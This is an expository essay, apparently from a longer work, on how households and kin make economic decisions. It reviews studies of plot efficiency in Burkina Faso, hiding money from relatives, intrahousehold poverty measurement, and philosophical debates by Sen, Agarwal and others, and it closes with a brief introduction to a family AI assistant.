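In much of Burkina Faso, husbands, wives and grown sons farm their own plots and also work on the household's common fields. These separate plots provide another way to check efficiency. If a husband and wife plant millet on similar plots in the same year, an efficient household will farm both with the same care. Each extra load of manure adds less to a plot's harvest than the one before, so a household that puts it all on one plot could grow more by moving some to the other.

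Udry (1995) tested this in *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, using a survey of 150 households in six villages. Interviewers visited about every ten days over three seasons, from 1981 to 1983, and recorded work, inputs and harvests on more than 4,600 plots. Women's plots produced more per hectare on average, because they were smaller and often had more valuable crops. But when Udry compared plots with the same crop in the same household and year, and adjusted for size, soil and location, women's yields were lower by more than 30% of the average yield. Men and children put less work into the women's plots, and almost all the manure went to the men's.

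Udry estimated that these households could have grown 5.89% more of these crops by moving the labour and fertiliser they already used between their plots. This is much less than the gap in yields, because anything the family moves to a wife's plot must be taken from another use. He also estimated that moving inputs between households in the same village would have raised output by 13%. So the households wasted some resources, but they shared them better within the family than neighbours did with each other.

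Udry could not rule out that women had worse land in ways the survey missed, but the differences he could measure did not support this explanation. Women's soil was about as good as men's, and the gap remained on plots within 100 metres of the house, so long walks to distant fields did not explain it. He also found no sign that men and women used different farming methods.

He suggested that the cause lay in what each person could promise. A woman receives land when she marries, which assures her of something of her own. Her husband might farm it more productively and pay her from the harvest, but she would have to rely on him to pay. The villages had almost no land rental market that she could use instead.

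Kazianga and Wahhaj (2013), in *Gender, social norms, and household production in Burkina Faso*, gave a different explanation. In their survey, the household head's plots had higher yields than similar plots belonging to anyone else, and men who were not heads did no better than women. They attributed this to a custom that requires the head to spend the earnings from some of his plots on shared household goods. His relatives therefore have a reason to work willingly on those plots, since they will benefit from the harvest, while a wife or a younger brother can spend the earnings from their own plots as they like. In support of this, Kazianga and Wahhaj found that heads spent more of their extra income on shared goods than other members did.

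Udry's own results give this explanation some support. He found that heads got higher yields than other men in the household, mostly their sons, by about 18% of the average. This gap is smaller than the one between men and women, so the head's position may explain only part of the gender gap in his villages. Either way, the household produces less than it could. Kazianga and Wahhaj disagree with Udry mainly about why. They argue that the custom reduces the problem by making the head's promise to share believable.

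Rangel and Thomas (2020), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, raised a more basic doubt. Using a 2014 national survey of Burkina Faso, they found the same gap between men's and women's plots, but the test also failed when they applied it to several plots belonging to one farmer. Taken literally, this would mean that individual farmers misallocate resources between their own fields. Rangel and Thomas think it more likely that plots differ in ways that farmers know about but surveys do not record. For example, Markus Goldstein and Udry reported that women leave their land fallow less often, which makes it less fertile.

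Rangel and Thomas studied what the same households bought and did not reject efficiency, as long as they allowed for enough decision-makers. Other researchers did reject it, using spending by about 500 households in one northern province, but Rangel and Thomas criticise how those researchers measured bargaining power.

These findings weaken Udry's estimate, but they do not show that the farms were efficient. A test based on shopping takes the household's total spending as given and examines how its members divide it. A family could put its manure in the wrong place, lose part of the harvest, and still divide its budget efficiently.

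### Money a spouse cannot see

An experimenter who controls the choice doesn't have to guess about hidden differences in soil. For *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, Ashraf ran an experiment in which husbands and wives from 146 married couples in the Philippines decided what to do with a sum of money. According to J-PAL's *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making in the Philippines*, men there traditionally hand their earnings to their wives, who manage the budget, and women often complain that their husbands keep some of their pay.

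Ashraf found that the choice depended on what the other spouse would know. Men who chose in private put the money into their own accounts. When their wives could see the choice, men committed the money to buying something for themselves, perhaps because their wives couldn't then redirect it. When the couple had to talk first, men put the money into their wives' accounts. Women as a group did not respond this way, but women whose husbands controlled the savings did, and the effect was stronger among men whose wives controlled the savings. Who controlled the savings seemed to matter more than the chooser's sex.

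If a couple already had an efficient agreement that both could enforce, it should not matter whether one spouse was watching the other. The collective model works best when spouses know what money there is and can hold each other to a bargain. These men apparently expected to lose control of any money their wives knew about. The experiment also makes it hard to identify one choice as the husband's real preference. He may have wanted the money for himself in all three conditions and given it to his wife because she asked, or he may have thought, once they talked, that it was hers to manage.

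### Without a binding agreement

Non-cooperative models do not assume that a household's decisions are efficient. Each member does what is best by their own preferences, given what they expect the others to do, and cannot rely on a promise that another member has reason to break.

Suppose a household head in Burkina Faso has one cartload of manure. It would add 10 to the harvest on his own plot and 16 on his wife's. He has to spend whatever he grows on food for everyone, while she would spend 4 of her extra 16 on food and keep the rest. If he cares only about the shared food, he will use the manure himself, because that adds 10 to the food instead of 4, and the household's total harvest will be 6 smaller than it could have been. Both could do better if she promised to hand over 11 after the harvest, but he has to decide months before he knows whether she will keep her promise.

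Haider, Smale and Theriault (2018), in *Intensification and intrahousehold decisions*, analyse a similar problem between a head, who gets the fertiliser, and a junior relative, who supplies the labour. Because they live together for years, each can punish the other for breaking an agreement. Cooperation can last if, for both of them,

U_c/(1 − δ) > U_s + δ·U_a/(1 − δ).

U_c is a person's utility in a season when both cooperate, U_s is their utility in the season they cheat, and U_a is their utility in each later season, after cooperation has broken down. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much next season matters to them compared with this one. If the three utilities are 10, 14 and 6, cooperation is worthwhile when δ is above 0.5. A son who plans to leave for the city next year may care too little about next season to keep cooperating.

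In farm surveys from 2009 to 2012, Haider and colleagues found that members of Burkinabe households shared fertiliser, but not efficiently. This places them between households whose members keep everything to themselves and households with a fully reliable agreement, which would have shared more evenly. Some economists have modelled spouses who each cooperate to a different degree, which may describe such families better than a choice between complete agreement and none.

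The suitable model also depends on the kind of decision. The collective model's success with food in Mexico is not surprising, because couples buy food every week, both spouses see it on the table, and either can complain the next day. Non-cooperative models are better suited to a bonus that only one spouse knows about, which is easier to keep, or a promised share of a harvest, which the other spouse may have trouble collecting. The unitary model can still be useful for predicting how much more a household will spend if its income rises and control of the money stays the same, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a benefit or law that changes who controls the money.

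### Counting the choosers

Economists can also use the collective model to estimate how many people influence a household's spending. In a household with one decision-maker, spending satisfies Slutsky symmetry. With two, it can depart from symmetry only in ways that a change in one weight could explain, and each further decision-maker allows another kind of departure. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The collective model*, suggest that economists could use this to find out whether children influence what a family buys. The method gives a minimum number, since it would count two people as one if their influence had the same effect on spending.

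Rangel and Thomas estimated the number of decision-makers in farm households in Burkina Faso, where about a third of these households include a man with more than one wife. Households with a single head had one decision-maker, those with one married couple and no adult sons had two, and larger households had up to three. So the number of preference-holders in a household can be estimated from data, and it can fall between one and the number of people who live there.

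But the count has a serious limit, because it misses anyone whose preferences have no influence on the household's spending. Her weight is zero, however strongly she wants something. When Lakshmi's father-in-law controlled all the money, a test like this might have found only one chooser among the many people in the house.

Whether a household can be modelled as one chooser also depends on who belongs to it, which was not always clear in Udry's survey. The interviewers defined a household as people who worked at least one field together and drew much of their grain from the same stores. Some relatives did a little of both. In those cases, the interviewers asked the household head and counted whoever he regarded as under his authority.

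## How should choices by wider kin be modelled?

Udry's interviewers had to settle who belonged to a household before they could study how it made decisions. The anthropologist Jane Guyer thought that this problem went beyond a few borderline cases in much of Africa. When she told people in two African societies that she planned to study household economics, they soon corrected her. Guyer (1980) reports in *Household budgets and women's incomes* that one reply was "Among us, a man and his wife do not share the same purse", and another was that there was a men's side and a women's side. She concluded that the usual picture of the household as a single decision-maker fits many African kinship systems poorly.

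A year later, in *Household and Community in African Studies* (1981), Guyer questioned the term "household". Scholars had taken it from research on peasant societies, where it suggests a stable local unit within a stratified society under a state. Many African societies had weaker class divisions and more flexible groups. A woman might eat with her husband's family, farm a plot of her own, save with other traders and inherit from her mother's side. The group that decides therefore changes with the decision, so an economist may need to study a different group for land than for meals.

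Descent also affects who has a say. Lowes (2018), in *Matrilineal Kinship and Spousal Cooperation*, points out that where people trace descent and inheritance through women, husbands have less authority over their wives, who have more support from their own kin. A wife's brother in another village might then have more say in a decision than someone who eats with her every day.

### Parts of one another

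Kinship might seem a better boundary than the household. Sahlins, in *What Kinship Is-And Is Not*, defines kinship as "mutuality of being", meaning that relatives are parts of one another, so each feels what happens to the other. Birth can create this tie, but so can adoption, living together or sharing food. *Hierarchy and conflict in mutual being* (Brightman, 2013) includes the example of a man who has to answer for a killing his brother committed.

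This sounds like a description of dividuals, but Sahlins thought anthropologists had confused the two ideas. In a passage that Schram quotes, he complained that the dividual was "threatening to become a universal form of pre-modern subjectivity", apparently because people had mistaken facts about kinship for facts about persons. His own subject was "the character of the relationships rather than the nature of the person", in words quoted by Allegra Lab's *What Kinship Is*. This distinction is useful for building a model because a man can feel his brother's disgrace as his own and still be a bounded individual, so an economist can study the tie without first deciding what a person is.

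The definition gives no rule for choosing which relative should get the money, and most people have more relatives than they can help. Brightman observes that the norms of kinship usually demand more than anyone can give. Swampy Cree speakers in Canada told him that their word for "friend" ought to cover all relatives but never does. Among the Paliyan, foragers in South India, men preferred to collect honey with their wives' brothers because they did not trust their own brothers. Brightman also doubts that Sahlins can leave rank out of his definition, since Sahlins himself describes a Maori chief as having a larger part in the shared ancestral being than other people. So relatives who feel each other's troubles may still have very unequal influence over what to do about them.

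### One pile of grain

If a group of families pooled everything they had, one family's bad harvest would leave them all slightly worse off instead of leaving that family much worse off. *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (Townsend 1994) tested for this in three villages in India's dry south, using records of 40 households in each from 1975 to 1984. Farmers there grew different crops on different soils, so a bad year for one could be an ordinary year for a neighbour.

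A simplified version of the test is

c = a + b·C + k·y,

where c is a household's consumption in a given year, a is a constant for that household, C is average consumption in the village and y is the household's own income. If villagers share all their risks, k is zero. Everyone's harvest goes, in effect, into one pile of grain, and only the size of the pile matters.

For total income and crop profits, Townsend's highest estimate of k was 0.14 and the median was 0.05. A household that lost 100 rupees while its neighbours lost nothing would typically cut its consumption by about 5 rupees. Illness and unemployment also had little effect. Townsend could still reject full sharing statistically, and some people had much less protection than others. In the village of Aurepalle, landless households cut their consumption by about 36 rupees for every 100 they lost, and farmers by about 4.

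These figures show that families kept eating, but not that their relatives fed them. Much of the protection came from credit, and a moneylender's loan can replace a lost harvest without sharing among kin. Townsend measured mainly food and clothing, which families may protect by giving up other things. He thought relatives might be a better group to test than villages, but his sample did not record which households were related. He cites a study of related families in the United States by Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, who found that each family's consumption depended on its own income. That should not happen if the families shared one budget, although Townsend thinks the study's assumptions may have caused part of the result.

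### Money that relatives cannot see

People hide money from their wider kin, just as some spouses hide it from each other. Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, measured how much people would give up to do so. In 2009 they held sessions in 26 villages in western Kenya, with an average of 83 people at each. Every participant privately received either 80 or 180 shillings, and could save it or invest some of it. A coin toss then multiplied the investment by five or wiped it out.

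Some participants could keep their results secret. Others had to announce to the whole room how much they had invested and whether they had won, but not how much they had saved. A woman with 180 shillings could therefore pass for someone with 80 if she invested no more than 80. Each shilling invested returned 2.5 on average, so if she would otherwise have invested 120, hiding her money cost her 60 shillings in expected earnings, more than half a day's pay for a typical full-time worker in the sample.

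Among women with the larger sum, those who faced an announcement were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less. When close relatives were in the room, the difference was 42 points. Jakiela and Ozier found no such effect among men, and a husband's presence did not explain the effect among women. Jakiela and Ozier did not randomize whose relatives came, so the women with relatives present may have differed in other ways. But having relatives who lived in the village and stayed away did not have the same effect.

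Some participants could also pay between 10 and 60 shillings to avoid the announcement. Of those who could afford it, 30% did, paying an average of 15% of their earnings from the experiment. Stage fright probably wasn't the reason, since anyone could ask a researcher to make the announcement for them. Jakiela and Ozier estimated that women expected to lose about 4% of visible income to other people, and nearly twice that if relatives were watching. In villages where more women hid money, households owned fewer durable goods and farmers were less likely to use fertiliser, though poverty could be a cause of hiding as well as a result.

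Baland, Guirkinger and Mali (2011), in *Pretending to Be Poor*, found that for 19% of loans from credit cooperatives in Cameroon, the borrower had enough savings in the same cooperative to cover the whole amount. Borrowing instead of using those savings cost about 24% a year in net interest. Members explained in interviews that taking a loan signalled to friends and relatives that they had no savings to share.

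*Pretending to be poor* acknowledges that more ordinary motives may explain part of this. The cooperatives limited loans to between three and five times a member's savings, so someone who spent her savings could borrow less in an emergency. The 19% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of borrowers who were pretending.

Carranza, Donald and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Tax*, asked whether the pressure to share also makes people work less. They ran an experiment with 474 workers at cashew-processing factories in Côte d'Ivoire, whose pay depended on the quantity of nuts they peeled. Workers reported giving 25–35% of their income to people outside their household. A randomly chosen group could open a private savings account that accepted only earnings above their previous level and held the money for three to nine months. They would still take home as much cash as before,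 so they could give as much to others.

Of the workers who got the offer, 43% accepted. Average earnings across the whole group, including those who declined, rose by 9.4% compared with workers who had no offer, and attendance rose by 6.5%. Carranza and colleagues found no discernible fall in what workers gave to other households.

Workers might want a locked account simply to help them resist temptation, so in a further experiment the researchers offered some workers a private account and others an account that the bank would tell their friends and relatives about by text message. Of those offered the private account, 60% took it, compared with 14% of those offered the public one. Nearly everyone who refused the public account said that it would bring more requests for money. Workers offered the private account also earned 8.8% more, although this estimate is less certain (p = 0.063). The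 effects were no stronger among women with partners, so these women were probably not hiding money mainly from their husbands.

Carranza and colleagues cite similar evidence from Squires (2024), who studied how much owners of very small businesses would pay to keep a windfall secret, and estimated that the pressure to share substantially reduces productivity. The pressure also exists outside Africa. They quote Carol Stack's 1974 book about a Black community in the United States, where a couple spent their entire inheritance on relatives' needs within six weeks.

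### Paying for the nephew

Suppose the nephew in the household with one sum of savings is the son of the wife's elder sister. His parents cannot pay his school fees, so they ask for help.

An economist could treat the two families as one larger household and add the boy's parents to the weighted sum. If the wife, her husband and his mother have equal weights, their utilities add up to 16 for the school fees, 19 for the clinic and 17 for the roof, so they choose the clinic. If the boy's parents each get 10 from the fees and nothing from the clinic or the roof, and all five people have equal weights, the total for the fees rises to 36 and the larger household chooses the fees. It would still choose them if the parents had less weight than the others, as long as the two together had more than one-eleventh of the total and the other three divided the rest equally.

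The choice therefore depends heavily on who is in the sum, and the model has no rule for which relatives to include. The boy's father may have brothers, and the husband's mother may have other children. The model also assumes that relatives know what there is to share, so it cannot explain why someone would borrow her own savings. It fits Townsend's results better, since the villagers' food consumption was fairly close to what a single budget would produce.

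A network model gives each household its own budget and follows the gifts and loans between them. *Extended Family and Kinship Networks* (Cox and Fafchamps, 2006) describes how households in developing countries rely on ties to kin for their livelihood and sometimes their survival. A wife might pay her nephew's school fees because she loves him, expects help later or fears what her sister will say if she refuses.

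The network model can also explain hiding. If relatives take a share t of whatever they can see, it is worth paying p to hide an amount h whenever p < t·h. At Jakiela and Ozier's rate of 4%, hiding savings of 500 is worth up to 20, and at 8%, up to 40. In the nephew's case, the result may depend on whether his mother knows about the savings. But a single tax rate treats every request alike, whereas an elder sister asking for school fees may have a much stronger claim than a cousin asking for a new phone.

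*The economic consequences of mutual help in extended families* found that most transfers in western Cameroon went from elder siblings to younger ones early in life, and that the younger ones later helped when the elder had children. The paper interprets this as a system of credit, which a network model could include by recording past gifts. If the boy's mother once paid for the wife's schooling, his fees repay that help. If the wife is the elder sister, she may have no such debt, even if she loves her nephew just as much.

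Modelling kin as a set of roles takes this further by letting each person's claim depend on the decision and on the source of the money. In the notation of the collective model, the weight μ becomes μ(d), where d is the decision. For this family, the claims might look like this:

| Source of the savings | Strongest claim | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| The wife's trading | Her elder sister's, for the boy | School fees |
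| The husband's wages | His mother's | Clinic |
| The family's shared fields | Everyone who lives in the house | Roof |

The amount of money and everyone's feelings are the same in all three rows. The kinship system could also change the table. Where descent passes through women, the boy belongs to his aunt's lineage, which may strengthen his claim on her. Where it passes through men, people may expect his father's brothers to pay.

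Claims and gifts also have different consequences. Brightman quotes an Inuhuit man in Greenland who told the explorer Peter Freuchen not to thank anyone for meat, because his share was his by right. "With gifts you make slaves just as with whips you make dogs," he added. The sister can accept the fees as an equal if they are her due, but if they are a favour, she and her husband may become dependent on the people who paid, and might prefer not to ask. A network model that records only the payment would omit this difference.

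The main weakness of the roles model is that someone could invent a rule to fit any choice after seeing it. To test the model, researchers would have to ask people in advance who may claim what from whom, and then check whether the money went to the people with those claims. The sibling pattern in Cameroon is promising because birth order is easy to record before anyone asks for help.

For the nephew's fees, the best starting point is a network in which the strength of each tie depends on people's roles. The network records who has money and who knows about it, and the roles help to predict whose request will succeed. Treating the families as one larger household is a reasonable shortcut for studying how a village gets through a drought, but a poor way to predict which child goes to school.

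### Who the hidden money is for

"I am tired of giving [people] money," a factory worker in Côte d'Ivoire told an interviewer in 2016. The worker had taken the job to pay personal expenses, but other people kept asking for the earnings. This sounds like a private self whose wishes differ from those of relatives, and the experiments support that reading, since people gave up money to keep control of what they had. Anyone who thinks a person's wishes are simply those of her kin has to explain why she would pay to deceive them.

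But the experiments show more clearly who people hid money from than who they kept it for. In Jakiela and Ozier's sample, only 12% of women lived in the same village as their mothers, compared with 50% of men, because wives usually move to their husbands' villages. A woman who hides 100 shillings from her in-laws may be saving it for her children or her own mother, in which case she is choosing among her obligations rather than escaping them. Similarly, the Cameroonian borrowers pretended to be unable to help their relatives instead of telling them they had no right to ask, which leaves in place the rule that people with money should share it.

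Hiding is also consistent with Strathern's account, in which people in Hagen set some relations aside in order to act on others, and nobody can see into another person's mind. It doesn't conflict with Sahlins's definition either, since people can feel each other's misfortunes without showing each other their savings.

Some people may hide money to spend on themselves, though. A worker may just want a radio, and almost any purchase can be described as a duty to someone. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could track how people spend the money after a locked account opens, and ask whether they also hide it from relatives whose claims they accept. They would have to ask the savers, because the relatives may not know the money existed.

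## Who loses when the group is taken as the unit?

Governments usually measure poverty by household. They divide a family's spending by the number of people in the house, sometimes adjusting for children's smaller needs, and then count either everyone or no one there as poor. Anybody who gets less than an equal share can be poor without appearing in the figures.

In *Intrahousehold Inequality*, Chiappori and Meghir (2014) imagine a country of identical couples, each with an income of 100. By the usual measure, there is no inequality. Then some of them divorce, leaving each husband with 75 and each wife with 25, and a statistician reports that inequality and poverty have risen. But if the husbands had been consuming 75 and the wives 25 all along, nobody's consumption has changed, and the wives were just as poor when they were married.

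### How much household figures miss

Using data from the Philippines, Haddad and Kanbur (1989) found in *How serious is the neglect of intrahousehold inequality?* that ignoring differences within households put measured levels of inequality and poverty off by about 30%. Later papers cite a range of 30 to 40% from the published version, for inequality in calorie adequacy, which compares what people eat with what they need. Haddad and Kanbur also found that household and individual data gave fairly similar pictures of how inequality varied across the population. Household figures may therefore be good enough for locating poor groups but much less reliable for identifying which individuals are poor.

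In *Children's Resources in Collective Households*, Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur (2013) estimated how families in Malawi divided their resources. If everyone in a household got an equal share, 91% of people would be living on less than $2 a day. With the estimated shares, the poverty rate was about 60% for men, 85% for women and more than 95% for children. Assuming equal shares therefore overstated poverty among adults and understated it among children.

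*Individual-Level Inequality* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2026) reviews this and similar research. In the United States, 11% of childless couples were below the household poverty line, but 15% to 18% of the individuals in such couples were poor, more of them women than men. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Child Poverty in Consumption* (Aminjonov, Bargain and Colacce, 2025) estimates that women in 45 mostly low- and middle-income countries consume about a fifth less than men on average. It attributes 13% to 32% of global inequality in consumption to differences within households, depending on the measure.

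Women lose in only some countries. Aminjonov and colleagues found a statistically significant gap in 23 of the 45 countries. In a Dutch survey of couples with children, husbands and wives spent almost the same amount on themselves, €311 and €303 a month. Japanese husbands spent about twice as much on themselves as their wives did. In Belgium, women's share of a couple's private spending averaged 35% in the quarter of couples where it was lowest and 61% in the quarter where it was highest, so a national average would have hidden both the couples in which the woman had less and those in which she had more.

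### Working backwards from clothes

The figures for Malawi and the 45 countries are estimates based on spending on men's, women's and children's clothes. Because such spending reveals only changes in people's shares, economists need a further assumption to work out how large the shares are. Cherchye and colleagues describe a simple version of the method, which fits this equation to the share of the household budget spent on each type of person's clothes:

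w_t = a_t + b_t·ln(y)

Here t stands for men, women or children, w_t is the share of the budget spent on their clothes, and y is the household's total spending. The estimated share of all resources that goes to each type is

η_t = b_t/(b_men + b_women + b_children).

Suppose that when a household's spending doubles, the share of its budget spent on men's clothes rises by 0.5 percentage points, on women's by 0.3 and on children's by 0.2. The method estimates that men receive 50% of the household's resources, women 30% and children 20%. It assumes that if each person's own resources doubled, the share they spend on clothes would rise by the same amount, here one percentage point. If the man has half of the household's resources, a one-point rise in his own share adds half a point to the household's.

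A woman who likes clothes more than her husband does would not distort the result, because her taste changes a and not b. But if women's spending on clothes rises faster with their resources than men's does, the method gives women too large a share. The method also assumes that shares stay the same as total spending rises, although Cherchye and colleagues found in their own earlier work on elderly Dutch couples that wives' shares rose with spending.

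*Validating the Collective Model of Household Consumption Using Direct Evidence on Sharing* (Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti, 2018) tested a similar method against a survey in Bangladesh that had recorded each person's private consumption. The method predicted the division between parents and children well on average and detected that families favoured boys. It was less accurate for husbands and wives, overstating women's poverty and understating men's. A similar error could explain part of the gap between men and women in Malawi.

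The figures for children have a different weakness, since a small child needs less than an adult. Aminjonov and colleagues estimate that child poverty is about two and a half times women's, assuming children and women have the same needs. The gap closes if children are assumed to need somewhat less and siblings to save a good deal by sharing things such as clothes. The Philippine calorie figures avoid this problem because they already adjust for each person's needs.

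### The woman who answers for her family

Cherchye and colleagues also give a moral reason for studying individuals. They argue that individuals hold preferences, and that a person's welfare depends on how far their preferences are satisfied. But on this view, the mother who ranked her own treatment last would be better off with a new roof than with a visit to the clinic.

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses observers' frequent reports that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars, including Veena Das and Ralph Nicholas, doubted that the idea of personal welfare made sense in such societies.

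Sen takes the reports seriously but rejects that conclusion. Women in the same society differ in how they see themselves, and they may change their minds after taking paid work or becoming involved in politics. Hunger and illness also harm a woman whether or not she describes them as harms to herself. Her silence may even help keep her share small because, as Sen writes, "acute inequalities often survive precisely by making allies out of the deprived".

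Amartya Sen judges well-being by what a person is able to do or be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness or appearing in public without shame. He distinguishes this from agency, which includes a person's success in pursuing other goals. A woman may achieve such a goal, just as she may act on a commitment, and be worse off for it.

Sen calls family life a cooperative conflict, because its members gain from living together but disagree about how to divide what they gain. Economists often model this with a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains over what they would have if they failed to agree. Suppose a couple has 100 to divide, and that alone he would have 30 and she would have 10. If both care only about their own share, he gets 60 and she gets 40. But suppose she regards a quarter of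 whatever he has as a benefit to herself. If h is his share and w is hers, they now maximise

(h − 30) × [(w + h/4) − (10 + 30/4)], where h + w = 100.

Suppose a man and a woman divide 100 by Nash's bargaining formula, and alone he would have 50 and she would have 10. He gets 70 and she gets 30. If she counted half of what he has as a benefit to herself, she would get only 10, the same as if she were alone. Sen doesn't commit himself to Nash's formula, but he also expects a woman to get less when she puts little value on her own well-being, when she would be worse off alone, or when her relatives think she contributes less.

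People tend to judge contributions by money earned rather than hours worked, so a woman who cooks and farms all day may seem to contribute little. Sen notes that in Punjab and Haryana, where few women earned money outside the home, there were 87 or 88 women for every 100 men, compared with 103 in Kerala. The pattern fits his theory, though Kerala differed from the northern states in other ways.

On Sen's argument, the mother's ranking of roof, fees and clinic is evidence of what she will press for, but poor evidence of how ill she is. The ranking also affects whether she gets treated, because the clinic would win the family's vote if she moved it up one place, whereas with her current ranking, more bargaining power would only get her the roof. To find out whether she is losing out, someone would have to ask whether she can climb the steps or sleep through the night.

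Under this approach, a son or an official could overrule any woman whose answer he disliked by saying that she did not understand her own interests. But Sen's distinction between well-being and agency does not require overruling her, since her relatives can tell her what treatment would do for her and still accept an informed refusal.

### Silence without agreement

The economist Bina Agarwal thought Sen gave too much weight to women's perceptions. In her view, women in South Asia often see their own interests clearly but lack the power to press them, and what looks like acceptance may be the best of a few bad options. She pointed to ways women resist in private, including selling crops secretly, hiding rice and pretending to be possessed by a spirit.

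One of her examples comes from the anthropologist Kathryn March's work with the Tamang of Nepal. A woman called Nhanu had bought an expensive bronze drinking bowl with the profits of her trading journeys and left it at her parents' house. After her father died, her brothers divided the family's property and put the bowl in one brother's share. Nhanu noticed at once and was dismayed, but sat quietly. Her silence did not mean that she agreed, and she got the bowl back only because another brother said it was hers.

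Threats can also work without being spoken. Agarwal observes that a man in northern India rarely has to tell his sister that he will cut her off if she claims her share of the family's land, because she already knows what she would lose if they quarreled.

Some experimental evidence supports Agarwal. *Cooperative conflicts and gender relations* (2013) uses games with husbands and wives in south-east Uganda to question both Sen's emphasis on women's low perceptions of their own welfare and the idea that bringing cash into the household is the basis of bargaining power. The Kenyan women who gave up earnings to hide money from relatives also knew they had something to protect, though some may have been protecting it for their children.

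Sen and Agarwal agree that a woman's options outside the household matter. Talking to other women might change her mind if she doesn't recognise that she is losing out, but if she already does, she needs something to bargain with. Agarwal stresses the importance of land in rural South Asia. Some elderly women in northern India, for example, promise their land to whichever relative looks after them best.

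Asking the mother again when her son is out of the room could show which explanation fits her. If she puts the clinic first, she knew what she wanted all along. If she gives the same answer, she may have learned to expect little, or she may mean it. Both explanations can be true of one person, as they were of Lakshmi, who knew what she wanted for her children but trusted her in-laws to look after her if she was dutiful.

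### What the group may ask

Whether the family wrongs the mother by leaving her untreated is a moral question. For a normative individualist, her suffering counts because it is hers, which makes it harder to justify a sacrifice "for the family" without saying who gains. But this does not guarantee that she is treated, since an individualist who only adds up welfare would leave her untreated if the others gained more than she lost.

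The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in traditional African thought, the community confers personhood. A baby is not yet a full person but becomes one by going through rites and carrying out the duties of each stage of life, and can fail to do so. Duties to the community therefore come before rights.

The mother can fare better under Menkiti's view than under individualism. As an older woman who has raised children, she has high standing as a person, and her son has a duty to get her treated whether or not she asks. A new daughter-in-law benefits less, because she has many duties and little standing. She is still human even if she is not yet a full person in Menkiti's sense, so his view does not imply that others may hurt her. But if her rights depend on doing her duties, she will have trouble objecting to the duties themselves.

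The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti had gone too far. He agreed that people are born into relationships and owe one another a great deal. He also thought they can reason, make moral judgments and choose, so they can question what their community expects of them and sometimes reject it. Gyekye based individual rights on these capacities and called his position moderate communitarianism. He still allowed the common good to override a right in some cases, and the philosopher Bernard Matolino has argued that this leaves him closer to Menkiti than he admitted. Overriding a right is easier to defend when it means making everyone help repair a flood bank than when it means making a widow stay with her in-laws to prevent gossip.

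Feminist philosophers have developed a similar idea called relational autonomy, also the title of a book Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited in 2000. These philosophers start from the observation that people learn to weigh reasons and trust their own judgment through relationships, and can lose that confidence if someone constantly belittles them. Relationships shape the person who judges them, but that person can still find fault with them. For example, a woman who learned to value honesty from her father can use that standard to criticize him for lying to her.

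These philosophers would disagree about the mother. On Marilyn Friedman's account, the mother can be autonomous in putting herself last if she has thought about it and stands by it. Marina Oshana would also ask whether she is in a position to live differently. Andrea Westlund would ask whether she is prepared to answer for her choice. If the wife asked why she had put the clinic last, the mother might reply that the boy has his whole life ahead of him, a reason they could discuss. If she could only repeat that it was not her place to want anything, that would be more worrying.

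### Two separate questions

Whether persons are made of relations is a separate question from whether anyone's suffering may be traded away for the group. A utilitarian can believe in completely separate individuals and still approve of the trade whenever it raises total welfare. John Rawls objected to utilitarianism for this reason, saying that it did not take the distinction between persons seriously. Someone can also consistently believe that a wife is composed of her ties to other people and that nobody may let her go hungry. Strathern herself described male domination as overriding women's particular interests.

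There is a more serious argument for linking the two. It makes sense to have a bad tooth pulled now to avoid worse pain later, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. If relatives are parts of one another, perhaps the nephew's education can compensate the mother for her illness in the same way. In a related argument about personal identity, Derek Parfit suggested that if the boundaries between people are less deep than we suppose, it may matter less who receives a benefit and more how large it is.

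This is plausible for some benefits. The mother may take pleasure in the boy's success and count it as part of her own life. But his success won't help her breathe, and in Malawi a father's dinner does not feed his daughter, however closely they are related. Sahlins's "mutuality of being" could explain why the father feels her hunger too, but she would still feel it. Someone who defends a sacrifice because relatives are parts of one another therefore has to show that the benefit reaches the person making the sacrifice. The same idea can also count against the sacrifice, since harming the mother then also harms her son.

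### Objecting and leaving

A right to dissent or leave seems hard to fit into a relational account. If a woman consists of her relationships, ending them appears to destroy the person the right was meant to protect. And if her family made her who she is, it is not obvious what grounds she would have for opposing it.

One answer is that she has other ties. Sen points out that being a member of a family is only one of a person's many identities. At the 1981 moka, a woman challenged her husband and elder son by speaking for a younger son. Agarwal quotes women in Bangladesh who had joined groups organised by BRAC, a development organisation. They had noticed that wives from rich households could spend days in town for a court case without anyone accusing them of breaking purdah, the rules that seclude women, while a poor woman who went to a meeting for one day was condemned. Together, they began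 to question whether the rule was legitimate, and their new relationships made it easier to object to the old ones.

Relational accounts also allow for leaving. A Hagen wife has already left one clan to join another. But the terms of leaving can be harsh. A Kewa wife who left her marriage lost what she had put into it.

The harder case is a woman who has no other relationship to appeal to. If she can object only on behalf of somebody else, she may ask for treatment so that she can look after her grandchildren, but not to relieve her own pain. A relational account can give her that right only by adding the premise that her suffering matters even if nobody else shares it. This premise is compatible with the account, and Gyekye's version comes close to including it, but it does not follow from the claim that persons are made of relations.

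A right to leave can also help people who never use it. Cherchye and colleagues describe US research showing that married women received a larger share of household resources when divorce laws became more favourable to women. But the right helps someone with nowhere to go much less. The mother cannot divorce her son, and if she has no land or income, moving out would leave her homeless and still without treatment. A pension in her own name would probably help her more, if she were willing to spend it on the clinic.

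## How should an AI system serve a household or a group of kin?

Some families already share an AI assistant. CC, an experimental agent from Google, began in December 2025 as an assistant for one person. It connected to that person's email, calendar and files, and sent them a summary of the day each morning (Google, 2025). In September 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced that Google Labs, the company's unit for experimental products, was expanding CC to groups, starting with families and households.

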